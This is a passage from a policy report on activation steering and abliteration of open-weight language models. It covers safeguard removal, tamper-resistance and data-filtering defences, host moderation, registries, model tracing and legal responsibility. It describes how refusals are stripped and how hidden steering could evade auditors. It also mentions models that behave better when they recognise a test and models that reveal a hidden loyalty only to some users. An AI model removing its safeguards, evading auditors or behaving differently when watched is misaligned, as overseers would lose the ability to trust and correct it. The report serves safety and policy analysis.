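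Two members of the team later found a better correction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used software to search for whatever part of a vector weakens refusals, instead of assuming that it matches the known refusal direction. The search tries to restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping the trait about as strong and without making the model refuse more innocent requests. In the Qwen model with 14 billion weights, harmful requests succeeded 9.0% of the time without steering and 26.8% with it, averaged over several kinds of attack. The simple correction lowered this to 18.8%, and the new one lowered it to 7.5%. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the rate rose from 1.5% to 12.5% with steering and fell to 2.3% with the new correction.

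These results cover three models and the three traits that were easiest to steer, so the method may do worse elsewhere. Still, they suggest that much of the accidental damage is avoidable if the person steering knows to look for it. A company that checks only whether its chatbot has become more helpful would miss the damage. In *Steering Externalities*, steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct for helpfulness cut its refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, which looks like a small improvement, but it also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%.

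### Whether users would switch to other methods

Further training is the alternative to steering that matters most for policy, because it can produce the same kind of modified model. If a government restricted steering tools but not cheap fine-tuning, people who wanted a model that doesn't refuse requests could fine-tune one instead. This is the substitution argument against rules that apply only to steering.

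Uncensored models were already multiplying on Hugging Face in mid-2023, before researchers published the finding that led to abliteration in 2024. People made them by training on data with the refusals taken out, or on openly harmful material. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that used a cheap form of fine-tuning to remove most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Other people merge an uncensored model with a more capable one. This history makes separate rules for steering and fine-tuning hard to justify. Xu and colleagues' result that steering and common forms of fine-tuning are variants of one equation weakens the case further.

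But fine-tuning is not a perfect substitute, because it needs suitable data and more skill. Abliterated models spread rapidly after the process became easier, which suggests that convenience matters. Some people would give up if the easiest method disappeared. If 1,000 people would use an abliterated model for fraud, and 900 of them would switch to a fine-tuned one, a rule that made abliterated models unavailable would stop at most 100. Nobody knows the real proportion who would switch, and it probably differs between bored teenagers and criminal gangs.

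Most users don't need a steering tool, because they can download a model with its safeguards already removed. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, five accounts supplied 60.6% of downloads, and one of them hosted 1,593 repositories. The people running such accounts probably have the skill to change methods, so a rule aimed at abliteration software might barely reduce the supply. A rule about publishing any model whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed would apply whichever method they used. Copies could still reappear after a host takes them down, and the rule would not affect jailbreaks or models that never had safeguards.

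The argument is weaker against rules on accidental harm. A company that weakens its chatbot's refusals by mistake is not looking for another way to weaken them, so requiring it to test steered models with harmful requests could prevent damage it never wanted. *Steering Externalities* points out that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so the same test should follow either change. Otherwise a company could avoid the test by fine-tuning instead, and the safeguards might still fail.

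## Whether technical barriers hold

Anyone who holds a model's weights can steer it, and no software can prevent this. To produce each token, the holder's computer has to multiply the weights by the incoming activations and keep the results in memory. Steering changes those results, and the holder can read or alter them at any layer. If the developer ships the model with a password check, a content filter or a program that rejects steering vectors, the holder can delete it or run the weights with other software, because these protections are separate from the weights.

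Casper and colleagues call such add-ons valuable but trivial to disable. The UK AI Security Institute still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misusers. Certified chips and encrypted models avoid this problem only because they never give the user usable weights.

A developer that wants to prevent harmful steering has three options. It can keep the weights private, tie the safeguards so closely to the model's abilities that removing the safeguards would ruin those abilities, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the model so that an attacker gains little by removing the safeguards.

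### Keeping the weights private

Keeping a model's weights private stops nearly all outside steering, but a single theft or leak can end that protection permanently. A model's large size does little to prevent this. Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). At one byte per weight, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A developer can reduce the risk by letting fewer people handle the weights, but every cloud company or approved researcher with a copy increases it.

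Running some of a model's layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's may not keep the developer's layers secret. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the withheld part of a small model when that part is small. Nobody knows how much harder this becomes as the model or the withheld share grows.

Competitors may also be able to copy a closed model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 with the best outputs of Anthropic's closed model Fable. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. If the accusation is true, the closed interface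 protected Fable's activations but did not stop Moonshot from copying some of its abilities into an open-weight model that anyone can steer.

Withholding a model loses its value once somebody else publishes an equally capable one, even if nobody steals or copies the original. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. It tested models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In the network, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

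UK AISI puts less weight on the network result because it comes from fewer tests. It also warns that the estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were unusually large advances in hacking ability. Later in July, the institute and its American counterpart tested how well Kimi K3 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder considers the results consistent with the same gap.

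Other estimates of the gap vary with the test and the models, but all are under a year. Raschka (2026) compared general scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware cites estimates of three to six months from Mozilla and six to seven months from the research group Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware also suggests that stricter American chip rules and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

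A delay of a few months gives defenders time to patch software, but it helps much less against biological weapons, because the human body can't be patched like software. It also doesn't stop a company from steering a chatbot to flatter its users or favour a sponsor, because the open-weight models already available are good enough for that.

A cautious developer controls only its own weights, so withholding them delays access only until a less cautious developer catches up and publishes. Governments could hold back several developers at once. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes Chinese draft rules from October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. Rules like these might make developers more careful about which weights they publish.

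### Tying safeguards to abilities

Developers of tamper-resistant training often report that their safeguards survive harmful retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Independent testers get much worse results. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences outsiders have tested withstand only several hundred steps of retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The UK AI Security Institute is even more pessimistic, saying that a few minutes of retraining on dozens of examples is enough to undo current methods.

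*TamperBench*, the broadest comparison, applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. It looked for the most harmful result from tampering that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. A grader scored the harmfulness of each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Tampering raised the average harmfulness score above 0.74 in every model.

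Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model with a published defence built in. The original reached 0.88 under the worst attack. A defence called CRL, which extends the circuit breakers described earlier, left it at 0.87. TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, did best and lowered the worst result by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the original. About 8 of those 27 lost percentage points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

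*TamperBench* also applied seven defences to three models. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, roughly what random guessing would produce, and attackers could still raise average harmfulness to at least 0.70. A developer who chose either one would therefore lose most of the model's usefulness and get little protection. With four of the other defences, average harmfulness after attack stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models.

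The defences did better against a weak attack. When a defence called Booster was tuned against a weak attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 in a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in a Llama model. The full-strength attack still raised harmfulness to 0.82 or more. Another defence, CRL, reduced the damage from retraining on harmless material from 0.35 to 0.26. Such defences may be worth having against accidents and low-effort attacks, even though they fail against determined attackers.

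One result suggests that barriers may hold better against steering. An attack that altered models' internal representations while they were running did comparatively little harm to those with 7 or 8 billion weights. But this attack did not work by adding a steering vector, and a person who holds the weights can choose to retrain the model instead. Greater size did not help against retraining. In a smaller set of tests, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 under this kind of attack, while its 8-billion counterpart reached 0.83.

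These defences may fail because they are added too late in training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. If so, an attacker only has to remove the wrapper. Casper and colleagues suggest running the defences for much longer, or during the main training run, but say it is unclear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to matter.

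### Leaving out knowledge of biological weapons

Data filtering has held up much better. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. They tested the models on harmless facts that tend to accompany knowledge of biological weapons, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the wording of the options alone. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores in unrelated subjects.

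The researchers next tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what defences added after training withstood. Retraining on harmless text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

The computing cost of such an attack is still small. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which comes to about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. An attacker's main difficulty would be collecting enough suitable text and knowing how to use it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

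Filtering has not worked everywhere. The UK AI Security Institute mentions similar success at Anthropic, but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the method matter a lot. Outsiders can rarely check, because developers seldom publish how much they removed or how they tested the result. O'Brien and colleagues measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

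### Why steering cannot restore missing knowledge

A steering vector comes from the model's own activations, and a model that never learned a fact has no internal representation of it to strengthen.

Suppose a question has four plausible answers, and two models each refuse to answer it 90% of the time. The first model has learned the answer and gets it right 90% of the time when it does reply. The second has not, so it guesses and is right 25% of the time. Someone then steers both models until they never refuse:

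| Model | Correct answers before steering | Correct answers after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the answer | 10% × 90% = 9% | 90% |
| Never learned it | 10% × 25% = 2.5% | 25% |

The second model now always answers, but three out of four of its answers are wrong, and a user without expertise could not tell which to trust.

O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to this by searching for changes to the activations that would make the filtered models answer correctly. The models resisted the attack when they judged each answer separately, but the changes raised their scores surprisingly far on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that the models had become better at guessing from the options, since hidden knowledge should have raised scores in both formats. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models made this attack less effective.

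Unlike a vector, a document can give a model the facts that filtering removed. The same team wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still find answers in a text. Circuit breakers stopped the models from using the passages, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

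A search engine connected to the model could do the same job as those passages. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little danger, since its user could have searched directly. This is reasonable for facts that are easy to find and understand, but less convincing for a technical paper that the user could not follow without help. Human experts are also better than laypeople at finding specialist answers online. The same may be true of models, in which case a filtered model would be at a disadvantage even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

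### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI tried to leave out knowledge of hacking when it made Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more additional training. According to Maier, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among its training exercises. It removed both from the open-weight version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

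The company then compared models with and without the removals. Its test covers recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel, and counts a task as solved if the model produces a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
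| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3. The removals prevented only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

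The effect was probably so much smaller than in biology for at least two reasons. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text from the start, whereas Moonshot began with K3, which had already completed its main training. Second, hacking depends less on particular facts. Moonshot's test gives the model the program's source code and a short hint, so the model can find the flaw through general programming skill, which the company had good reason to keep. The result is therefore a reason for caution about late filtering and about filtering out hacking knowledge, but it is weak evidence about how well early filtering would work for biology.

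Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reports. This rule may preserve some of the delay gained by withholding weights, but it sets no fixed limit, because the level of hacking ability that Moonshot is willing to publish rises as the best closed models improve.

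### Whether larger models resist steering

Larger models might become harder to steer without anyone designing them that way. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability. It drifted into a list of body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake and began again with a mostly relevant answer, even though the steering was still on.

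Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. The rate was below 1% in each of the four smaller models, which had between 2 and 27 billion weights. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the large model's rate to 14.8%.

The five models also differed in design and training, so McKenzie and colleagues cannot attribute the gap to size. They may have missed some recoveries because they counted only those the model announced. Still, more than 96% of the large model's steered answers showed no such recovery. The experiment used harmless distractions, so it does not show whether a model would recover from steering that weakens its refusals. Someone who holds the weights can also change the model's resistance. When the researchers switched off 26 internal features associated with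 self-correction, the recovery rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal blog post, describes an attempt to steer models from Google's Gemma 3 family into calling a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. Weak steering had no effect and very strong steering produced nonsense, so only intermediate strengths could work. That usable range was narrower in larger models, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

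The experiment used one simple method and a handful of questions. One reader replied that larger models may need better vectors, and another had tested a different method on Gemma models with up to 12 billion parameters without finding a clear limit. The author agreed that steering a model towards a specific false claim might be unusually hard. Making a model more formal or more compliant does not require it to contradict facts it learned in training, so the result may not apply to the kinds of steering that matter most for policy.

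If resistance to steering did grow with model size, safety researchers would lose a useful way to make models less aware of tests. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. According to the post, outside testers at Apollo Research could not rule out that this partly explained how rarely Claude Opus 4.6 deceived them in February 2026. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering, so the same resistance could block both.

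Restricting access to these tools would probably hurt researchers more than misusers. Someone who wants a model without refusals can retrain it instead and does not care what else changes, as long as the model still works. Retraining is a poor substitute for a researcher testing cause and effect because it changes many things at once.

### How the barriers compare

The last column of the table concerns copies that people already have. A developer can always do better with its next model.

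| Barrier | Whom it stops | How it fails | Whether anyone can reverse the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Everyone outside the developer | Theft, a leak, distillation or a rival's open release | No |
| Hosted access for approved users | Anonymous users and people who fail the vetting | An approved user lies or misuses the account | Partly; the operator can close the account |
| Downloads for approved users | Anonymous users and people who fail the vetting | An approved user leaks the weights | No |
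| Filters shipped with open weights | Accidental and unskilled misusers | The user deletes the filter | No |
| Tamper-resistant training | People who make only a weak attempt | Full-strength retraining removes the safeguards | No |
| Data filtering | People who lack the missing texts or the skill to use them | Retraining, supplied documents, or overlap with useful skills | No |
| A model's own resistance to steering | A small share of steering attempts, including those of safety researchers | Retraining, or edits that weaken the resistance | No |

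## Whether registration and disclosure can be enforced

Technical barriers stop few determined people once a model's weights are public, so any further control would depend largely on record-keeping and disclosure requirements. These requirements work only if most people comply willingly, violations are noticed, and violators face consequences.

A company that wants customers has reason to register a steering vector or modified model and describe it properly, as does a researcher who wants others to use their work. Someone who uploads under a false name to help criminals has no such reason. A host can prevent missing entries automatically by having its upload page refuse a file until the maker fills in the required fields. False entries are much harder to catch. If a maker describes a vector as "more formal" and leaves out that it also weakens refusals, the entry still looks complete.

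### Files small enough to send in a message

Makers can also avoid hosts altogether, because steering vectors are tiny. The table assumes two bytes for each number, which is a common format.

| What someone shares | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A vector for one layer | 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes | 8 KB |
| A vector for each of 32 layers | 32 × 8 KB | 256 KB |
| A model with 8 billion weights | 8 billion × 2 bytes | 16 GB |

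The full model is about two million times as large as the single vector. Even the set of 32 vectors fits easily into an email, and one person could send it to another without anyone else knowing. A duty to register privately shared vectors would therefore be almost impossible to enforce without searching people's messages or computers, and such searches would be far out of proportion to most of what they found.

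Modified models are a better target for enforcement. A 16 GB model file is too large for most email and chat services, so anyone who wants to distribute one to thousands of people usually needs a host. Peer-to-peer networks are a way around this, since they have no single host that a government could regulate. But a rule that covers public hosts would still apply where most people look for models.

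### Tracing a modified model to its original

If somebody uploads a model called "Test model" and leaves the base model field blank, the host could compare its weights with those of known models. But further training or pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller) can change the weights so much that the comparison fails. Internal representations survive such changes better. Bartoszcze and colleagues count tracing a model's origin among the uses of representation engineering, so hosts could police steering with methods from the field that produced it.

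*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. An investigator gives the same 200 or so questions to the suspect model and a possible original, and records the activations at one layer of each. For each model, software builds a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of questions. It then compares the two tables and gives a score between 0 and 1. A high score means both models group the questions in much the same way, which is unlikely unless one descends from the other or they share an ancestor. The two models can have different numbers of activations, and shuffling the order of the activations does not change the score.

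The scores separated the models clearly in Zhang and colleagues' main test. Models derived from Llama-2-7B averaged 0.96 and unrelated models averaged 0.24. The method also held up after much more retraining than an older method based on weights could tolerate:

| Text used to retrain Llama-2-7B | Score from weights | Score from representations |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million tokens | 0.995 | 0.999 |
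| 13 billion tokens | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| 500 billion tokens | 0.255 | 0.995 |
| 700 billion tokens | 0.226 | 0.996 |

Zhang and colleagues also tried training a model to evade detection, but the training made the model unusable. Results were weaker for one model made by merging three others of different designs. It scored almost 1 against one of its sources but only 0.67 and 0.62 against the other two.

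The method can show which model a copy came from, but not how the copy was changed. In a toy example, one activation in the original model takes the values 1, 2 and 6 on three questions. The method first subtracts their average, 3, which leaves −2, −1 and 3. If someone writes a steering vector into the model that adds 10 every time, the values become 11, 12 and 16. Their average is 13, and subtracting it leaves −2, −1 and 3 again. The steered copy therefore scores exactly 1 at that layer, the same as an unmodified copy.

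An unrelated model might have activations of 5, 2 and 5, which leave 1, −2 and 1 after subtracting the average. With a single activation, the score comes from multiplying the matching entries, adding them up, squaring the result and dividing by the two squared lengths:

(−2 × 1 + −1 × −2 + 3 × 1)² ÷ (14 × 6) = 9 ÷ 84 = 0.11

Real steering would have some effect at later layers, and abliteration does not add a constant. But either change will probably have little effect on the score from a method that still gives 0.996 after 700 billion tokens of retraining. Tracing can therefore check a registry's entry for the base model but not its entry for the intended change. To find out whether somebody has weakened a model's refusals, a host has to send the model harmful requests and count how many it answers.

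Tracing also requires the suspect model's activations. A host can compute them because it has the complete file, but an outsider examining a commercial chatbot needs the provider's cooperation to get them.

### False alarms

A host would have to choose a threshold score above which it treats an undeclared model as a suspected breach. Although the averages of 0.96 and 0.24 are far apart, the host cannot tell from them how often an individual innocent model would score above that threshold. The gap between related and unrelated models also depended on the test material. It was about 0.8 with questions that test truthfulness and about 0.5 with texts about toxic language.

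Even a small error rate produces many mistakes on a large site. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, puts the number of models on Hugging Face at more than 3 million. If nearly all of them are innocent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent repositories would flag about 30,000 by mistake.

How reliable a flag is depends on how common breaches are. Suppose 10,000 of the two million repositories break the rule, and the detector finds 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,990,000. It would flag 9,500 repositories correctly and 19,900 wrongly. About two in three flags would be wrong, even though the detector is right about 99% of the repositories it examines. A host that automatically removed every flagged repository would mostly be removing repositories that follow the rule.

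Human review would fix much of this. At ten minutes for each of the 29,400 flags, it would take 4,900 hours, or about three people working for a year. Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy for about $12.9 billion, could afford that, but a small host run by volunteers might not. New uploads would add to the work every week.

Checking only the most popular repositories would reduce the number wrongly flagged without a better detector. If a host examined the top 1%, it would check 20,000 repositories and wrongly flag about 200. It would miss many modified models that hardly anyone downloads, but five accounts supplied most of the uncensored models downloaded in 2025.

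### What happened when hosts removed models

Image models provide the best evidence of what happens after a host removes files. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing platform Civitai banned models that recreate the likeness of real people. Many of these were small add-on files that, like steering vectors, are useless without a larger model. Civitai deleted at least 50,000, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had organised to save copies before the deadline, and by July more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face.

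The copies had generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so visitors to the site could not tell what they were for, but people who knew about the archive could still find them through a separate website. The ban had led people to disguise files that were once openly labelled, and a registry could do the same. Makers of abliterated models currently label them because the label attracts users. If an honest registry entry led straight to removal, many would stop writing honest entries.

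Even so, the ban would have made such a model harder to find for someone looking casually. The copies that 404 Media found amounted to about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, though more may exist elsewhere.

Hugging Face could easily have caught exact copies of the deleted models. Civitai identified each file by a fingerprint, and the researchers who had collected data from Civitai had a list of the deleted models' fingerprints. A host can automatically compare new uploads with such a list and will almost never flag the wrong file. But people can evade the check by altering the file, which takes about a minute.

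In practice, journalists did much of the monitoring. In July 2025, Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models it had found, as described in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face removed some but not all of them and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that many similar tools remained. Most of the uploaders identified in 2025 still appeared to have accounts, although the site had removed some or all of their files.

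### Hugging Face's current rules

Hugging Face's rules focus on a file's intended purpose. The April 2025 version, archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no changes to that version by October 2026. Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts. It can also moderate material outside the listed categories, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria for doing so.

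Anyone can report a repository on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the reporter chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. A public report is useful if a model card is wrong, because other users can see the complaint and the maker can answer it. It is less suitable for a dangerous vector, because it also tells people where to find the vector.

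An abliterated model falls into a grey area under a rule about design. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. In early October, Hugging Face removed one whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The account that had posted it still had another abliterated version of the same base model, with a less explicit name, and other accounts still had models that they openly marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

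A disclosure rule would be easier to apply consistently than a rule against models designed for crime, which requires moderators to judge the maker's intentions. A moderator can read a model card to check whether it reports how often the model refuses harmful requests, and can rerun the test if the figure looks doubtful. Hugging Face's stated values would support such a rule. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy*, from 2023, explains that the content policy is partly about consent to what users see, and people cannot consent to a change they have not been told about.

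### Hosted services

Companies that run modified models for customers are easier to regulate than people who share files. These companies have a name, a website and a way of taking payment, and they can end access by shutting down the service.

Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration.ai as a start-up in Palo Alto, California, founded in 2025. At the end of August 2026, the company launched a version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model, without many of the usual safeguards. Customers can use it in a web browser or connect their own software to it. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the company wants to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Some security firms find such models valuable for testing, while others prefer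 to fine-tune existing models.

A duty to disclose that the model is modified would change little here, because the company already advertises the modification. Customer checks and usage records would matter more. As of September 2026, the company had not introduced robust identity verification, according to SC Media. It offers a moderation layer, but customers set the restrictions themselves. A bank's security team can use the layer to control what staff do, but a criminal can open an account and choose no restrictions.

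The company's own page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, also advertises that it retains no customer data by default. Many legitimate customers want this, particularly those testing their own defences, because a thief could use a record of the weaknesses they find. But without records, investigators may be unable to learn what a customer did. A workable compromise would be to keep a verified identity, dates and volume of use for every account, and to store the text of requests only when an automatic check flags them as high-risk.

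An inspector could test compliance by opening an account and seeing what the company asks for. If the company asked for nothing, a regulator could order it to improve, and payment processors could refuse to serve it, as they threatened to do to Civitai. The company could then move abroad, and customers with suitable hardware could download a similar model and run it privately, though both are more trouble than opening an account in a browser.

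Rules can go unenforced even when models are easy to find. Hugging Face's Spaces service lets people use models on the site without downloading them. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* covers a 2026 study by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, which found that only 3% of the Spaces it audited had any moderation of the models' output. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing models there undressed a woman in a picture when asked, although Hugging Face prohibits sexual images of people made without their consent.

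### Testing for undisclosed steering from outside

Secret steering of an apparently ordinary chatbot is harder to detect. An outside tester has the best chance when a provider claims to run a particular open-weight model without changes. The tester can then download that model, send both versions the same questions under the same settings, and compare the answers.

In the earlier example, a sponsor pays to have its running shoes recommended in 60% of answers instead of 30%. With 100 answers from each version, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 7 percentage points. The tester would almost certainly notice a gap of 30 points, which is more than four times that.

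A subtler provider might raise the rate only from 30% to 33%. The tester would then need about 1,900 answers from each version just to make the expected gap twice the typical chance error. Across 10 million conversations about running shoes, the same change would produce 300,000 extra recommendations, so it could still be well worth paying for.

The tester also has to guess what to ask about. Checking 1,000 subjects this thoroughly would take 1.9 million answers from each version, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50 subjects that nobody had steered. Retesting those 50 with new questions would eliminate most of the false alarms. Asking more questions would not help if the provider steered the model only for certain customers or only during an election campaign, or switched the steering off for accounts that behaved like testers. Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed for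 a similar reason, because the models they questioned revealed their loyalty only to particular users.

Two versions of a model can also differ for harmless reasons. Providers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which slightly changes the answers, and many add their own instructions to each prompt. For a closed model, the tester has no unmodified copy to compare against. Outside tests can therefore justify asking a provider for an explanation, but they rarely prove that it used a steering vector.

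Access to the provider's records would make proof much easier. An auditor could pick past requests at random, rerun them on the declared weights with the declared prompts and vectors, and check that the activations match those the provider's machines produce for the same input. Mishra and colleagues' theorem implies that a hidden prompt almost surely cannot produce exactly the same activations as steering, so an auditor with access to the activations could in principle distinguish the two, setting aside complications such as rounding.

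A dishonest provider could still show auditors one system and customers another. Auditors would probably catch this only if an employee reported it, or if they sent unannounced requests from ordinary accounts and later asked to see the records of them. Large companies are the most likely to comply, because they have more to lose from being caught and more employees who might report it. A small company running a single steered chatbot might never be audited.

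### What a registry entry proves

Registration could also make people trust a file more than they should. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Crisostomi, Minut and Masi) shows that someone can corrupt a shared vector so that it still passes inspection, so a registry entry does not prove that the vector is safe.

A business that finds an unregistered vector on a forum will probably be suspicious of it, but might install a registered one without testing it, assuming somebody already has. If enough businesses did this, a bad vector could do more damage with a registry than without one.

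The fingerprint in the entry confirms only that the file a business downloaded is the one the maker registered. If the maker registered a bad file, the fingerprint will still match. A signature has the same limit because it only identifies the maker.

The registry's operator can reduce false confidence by making clear that it records files but does not approve them. Each entry should state who ran the tests, because an independent tester's results deserve more trust than the maker's own. A business should also test the vector with harmful requests that the maker did not choose.

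### The case for an incomplete registry

Defenders of registration can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a registry would be useful even if it covered only the large hosts, the businesses that build on modified models, and the providers that run them, because most people get their models through one of these. Huang reports that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face. Rules for that one site would reach more of these users than any attempt to find individual makers.

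Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, similarly distinguishes what is possible from what is easy. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this differs from distributing models without safeguards to everyone, with no restrictions.

The reply is most convincing for unintended harm, because a company that accidentally weakens its chatbot's refusals has no reason to avoid registering. It is also fairly convincing for secret steering by large providers, who would risk a great deal by lying in a record that an auditor might check. It is weak for deliberate crime, because the people who most need watching would send each other an 8 KB file instead of registering. Registration might still help investigators if a criminal used a registered model or bought access from a provider that kept records.

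How many people would comply also depends on what the registry requires. A ten-minute form will get more honest answers than one that takes a week, particularly from volunteers. Makers may also be more candid if an accurate entry protects them from blame for harm they had warned about.

Rules that bind only one host would be easy to avoid. Civitai's ban led people to move thousands of files to Hugging Face within weeks, and a strict rule at Hugging Face could lead them to move the files again. The large hosts would need to share fingerprints of the files they remove and require similar entries for the files they keep, so that makers who switched sites would face the same questions.

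## Who is legally responsible for a steered model

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight language model with 70 billion weights. Someone with no connection to the developer steers it to comply more readily with requests, writes the change into the weights and uploads the modified model to a host. A company downloads it and sells a chatbot built on it to customers in Europe and America. One customer uses the chatbot to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings.

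The customer has committed fraud, which ordinary criminal law covers whether or not anyone steered the model. It is less clear what legal duties the other four had. Current AI laws put most duties on the developer, a few on the company that sells the chatbot, and almost none on the person who did the steering. This is largely because regulators judge the importance of a change by how much computation it took, and steering takes little.

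### The five parties under European law

The European Union's AI Act separates general-purpose AI models, such as the one the developer published, from AI systems, such as the finished chatbot. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name, even free of charge or from outside Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these definitions. In December 2026, the five parties in the fraud case stand roughly as follows:

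| Party | Role under the AI Act | What it owes now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of the model | A copyright policy and a summary of the training material, and often more |
| Person who steers the model | Usually none | Nothing, unless the change is very large |
| Host | Not the provider of models that others upload | None of the provider's duties |
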